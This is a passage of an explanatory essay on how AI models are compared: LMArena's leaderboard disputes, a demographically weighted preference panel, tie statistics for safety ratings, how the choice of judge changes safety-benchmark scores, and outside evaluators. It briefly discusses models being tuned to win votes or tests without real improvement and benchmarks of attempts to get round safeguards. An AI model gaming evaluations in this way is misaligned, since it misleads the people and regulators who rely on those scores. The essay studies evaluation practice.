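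Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they started investigating after noticing that the site showed one of their models to voters unusually rarely. Their figures on private testing come from three months of data they collected from the site, so the figures can't show how common the practice was at other times.

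#### Llama 4 and the operators' replies

The best-known dispute began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. An experimental version of its Maverick model, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but it differed from the version that people could download. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the votes with the responses and changed its rules. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

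LMArena rejected the wider accusation of unfairness in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that all developers were welcome to submit models, so a company that submitted many had not harmed one that submitted few. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody outside the company could try them. The first argument is weak if, as Singh and colleagues suspect, some developers didn't know about private testing. The second is reasonable for a single unreleased model, but readers would still benefit from knowing that a winner was the best of 27 versions. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time.

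In 2025 the site's founders turned it from a university project into a company, which began to sell evaluations to model developers. Because the company earns money from some of the developers whose models it ranks, published rules and complete records are more important.

#### What a vote leaves out

Even if LMArena fixed all of these problems, its votes would still measure preference. Voters choose the response they like better and don't have to check any facts. This is how Wen and colleagues' small model could gain approval without becoming more accurate, and how irrelevant citations could win votes in the site's search section.

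Votes are an even poorer measure of safety. Most visitors ask ordinary questions, and both responses are harmless. When someone asks for something dangerous, that same person casts the vote and probably wanted an answer, so a model that rightly refuses is likely to lose.

### A panel chosen to resemble the public

Anyone can vote on LMArena, so its voters may not resemble the population. The crowdwork platform Prolific built a comparison called HUMAINE to address this. It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, divided into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*).

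Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, at least three times. They then chose the better model, or a tie, for reasoning, communication style, the flow of the conversation, "trust, ethics and safety", and overall performance. The researchers adjusted the scores to match the census so that overrepresented groups didn't have too much influence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among 28 models, with a 95.6% estimated probability of being the best. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. The researchers had collected similar numbers of comparisons from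 each group, so chance should have affected the ranks about equally for all three traits, and the larger effect of age is probably real.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that the preferred model in a pair also varies substantially between groups of votes on LMArena. It draws on the maximal lottery, a method from voting theory that gives each model a probability instead of naming one winner. The probabilities are chosen so that no rival would beat a model drawn using these probabilities more than half the time. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, each model gets a probability of one third. This represents the disagreement better than a ranking does, but a company buying only one model still has to choose.

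#### Why safety came out as a tie

HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of those on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes ties:

probability that A wins = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

probability of a tie = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is A's lead over B, and ν is how readily people declare ties on that question. For two equal models, a tie rate of 10% gives a ν of about 0.22, and a tie rate of 65% gives about 3.7. With a lead of 0.5, A wins 67% of comparisons and loses 25% at the lower ν, but wins 28% and loses 10% at the higher ν. Researchers therefore need many more comparisons to detect a difference in safety than an equally large difference in general appeal.

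The ties may mean that the models were equally safe, or that the conversations gave participants no chance to find out. The second explanation is very plausible, because about 72% of the conversations were requests for information and participants chose their own topics. Petrova and colleagues recommend setting up specific situations, such as requests for advice where a mistake could be serious. They could also split the question, because "Trust, ethics and safety" covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and harm. A participant who thinks one model is more reliable and the other less harmful may well choose a tie.

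A panel like this is affordable. The researchers collected about 24,000 comparisons and paid £9 an hour, and a typical session took 15 minutes. This implies roughly £54,000 in pay, before fees and the researchers' time. However, the study measured preference in two English-speaking countries and was run by a company that sells access to participants. Participants were not required to check what the models told them, although health was the most common topic.

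### Governments testing together

National AI safety institutes have tried a method closer to a shared safety test. In 2025 members of their international network, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. They translated a common set of more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. People and an automated judge both labelled the responses.

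With two sets of labels for the same responses, the institutes could tell whether a poor score in one language came from the model or from a judge that was weak in that language. The human labels also had problems, and the institutes concluded that annotators needed clearer guidelines. If two raters interpret "partly refuses" differently, one country's results can look worse than another's. Translation also complicates comparison, because a request that is plainly illegal in one country may be lawful or meaningless in another.

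The exercise tested methods on two models that were already public, so it doesn't rank developers. But it suggests that governments can agree on prompts and labels across languages, which is harder than getting companies in one country to agree on them.

### Which matters more, the prompts or the scoring?

Developers who wanted comparable results would have to agree on the prompts and on how to score the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much each choice affects the result. They took five safety tests, each with its own prompts and automated judge, and paired every set of prompts with every judge. They ran the resulting 25 tests on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five judges scored that response.

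The table shows what happened to responses to one set of prompts, called ForbiddenQuestions.

| Judge taken from | What it looks for | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any answer at all | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything ethically concerning | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Help that breaks a policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

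The first judge rated nearly every response unsafe, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it when they ranked models. Among the other four judges, the highest unsafe rate for the same responses was still almost four times the lowest. Two developers with identical models could therefore report unsafe rates of 12% and 45% if they used different judges.

Across the whole study, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the judge changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The judge mattered more than the prompts for eight of the 13 models. The researchers call this result suggestive rather than conclusive because the study included so few models.

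Rankings were more consistent across tests than percentages for the safest and least safe models. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. A finance model in the middle of the ranking moved by as many as nine places depending on the test. Buyers are most likely to need a ranking for these close comparisons, since they can rule out the worst models without one.

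The tests agreed more on some harms than on others. For fraud, the models' rankings on different tests had an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy it was 0.29, lower than the 0.69 correlation between the models' rankings on privacy and on other subjects within the same test. A model's privacy ranking depended heavily on who designed the test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found much of the disagreement in borderline responses, such as a refusal followed by an explanation, or a general account of how people use data breaches to find private information.

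All the judges were language models, so the study can't show how much human ratings would change. But guidelines for human raters involve the same choices, such as whether to count any answer or only one with usable details. Two developers could measure the effect by exchanging prompts and guidelines. Raters would judge both models' responses to both sets of prompts, once under each company's guidelines. If one model wins under all four combinations, the result doesn't depend on either company's choice of prompts or guidelines. In the earlier budget, rating all the responses a second time would add about $15,200 in pay.

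### What laws and outside evaluators require

The law doesn't yet settle these choices. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends testing and outside assessment. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, such rules leave open what counts as valid evidence, so developers have a lot of freedom in choosing prompts, scoring and what to report. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. None of these documents specifies how many people should rate a response, what to ask them or how to treat disagreement.

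CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

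Anthropic is giving outsiders unusually extensive access. In September 2026 it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Both arrangements could reveal far more than a published score, but Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

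METR's recent work also addresses different questions from a human rating study. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's own account of one kind of risk. The reviewers worked only from that report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Both reports give experts' judgements about one company, so they don't show whether its model gives more accurate or safer answers than a rival's.

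### Would a common protocol be worth it?

A common protocol for human ratings could standardise the questions, the rating scale, the training of raters and the treatment of ties. An organisation independent of the developers would collect responses from all the models in the same week, shuffle them, and give them to the same raters. This would prevent developers from choosing which rival models theirs are compared with or withholding bad results.

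Telephone engineers have an international standard, ITU-T P.800, for how listeners should rate speech quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Even so, they are wary of comparing scores from separate experiments, because listeners judge each recording partly against the others they hear that day. People who rate language model outputs probably also judge each response partly against the others they see. Including a fixed set of old responses in every study would show whether this year's panel is stricter than last year's, at least for responses of that quality.

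Gaming would be a serious problem, because developers would train for a test that customers and regulators relied on. The experiment with Arena data suggests that this can raise a score without much general improvement. Keeping the prompts secret and replacing them often would help, but outsiders couldn't check them, and developers would still receive each prompt when it was sent to their models. The organisation could publish prompts after replacing them, and have a second group of raters check whether the model that won on the public set also wins on the secret one.

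A fixed procedure can also be unfair to a model that works differently. In 2023 Anthropic complained that Stanford's HELM tests gave a misleading impression of its models, because HELM sent prompts to every model in the same format and Claude was designed for a different one. Current chat models handle different formats better, but some now search the web, ask questions before answering or work on a task for an hour. A protocol written for single replies would miss much of what they do. Its owners would have to revise it regularly, and each revision would make old and new scores harder to compare.

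Money is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for outside evaluation. At the earlier estimate of $31,500 per study, $1 billion would pay for more than 30,000 studies.

The hardest choice is whose standards to use. A single panel in California would give developers everywhere a reason to train for Californian tastes, but if each country wrote its own guidelines, the results would no longer be comparable. A reasonable compromise is to use the same procedure everywhere, but recruit a panel in each country and publish each panel's results separately. A large gap between panels on factual questions or serious crimes would be a reason to check the translation or the raters. Opinions differ more on insults and sexual content, so a company that wants to use a model in Kenya could look at the Kenyan panel's ratings,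 even if the model ranks higher somewhere else.
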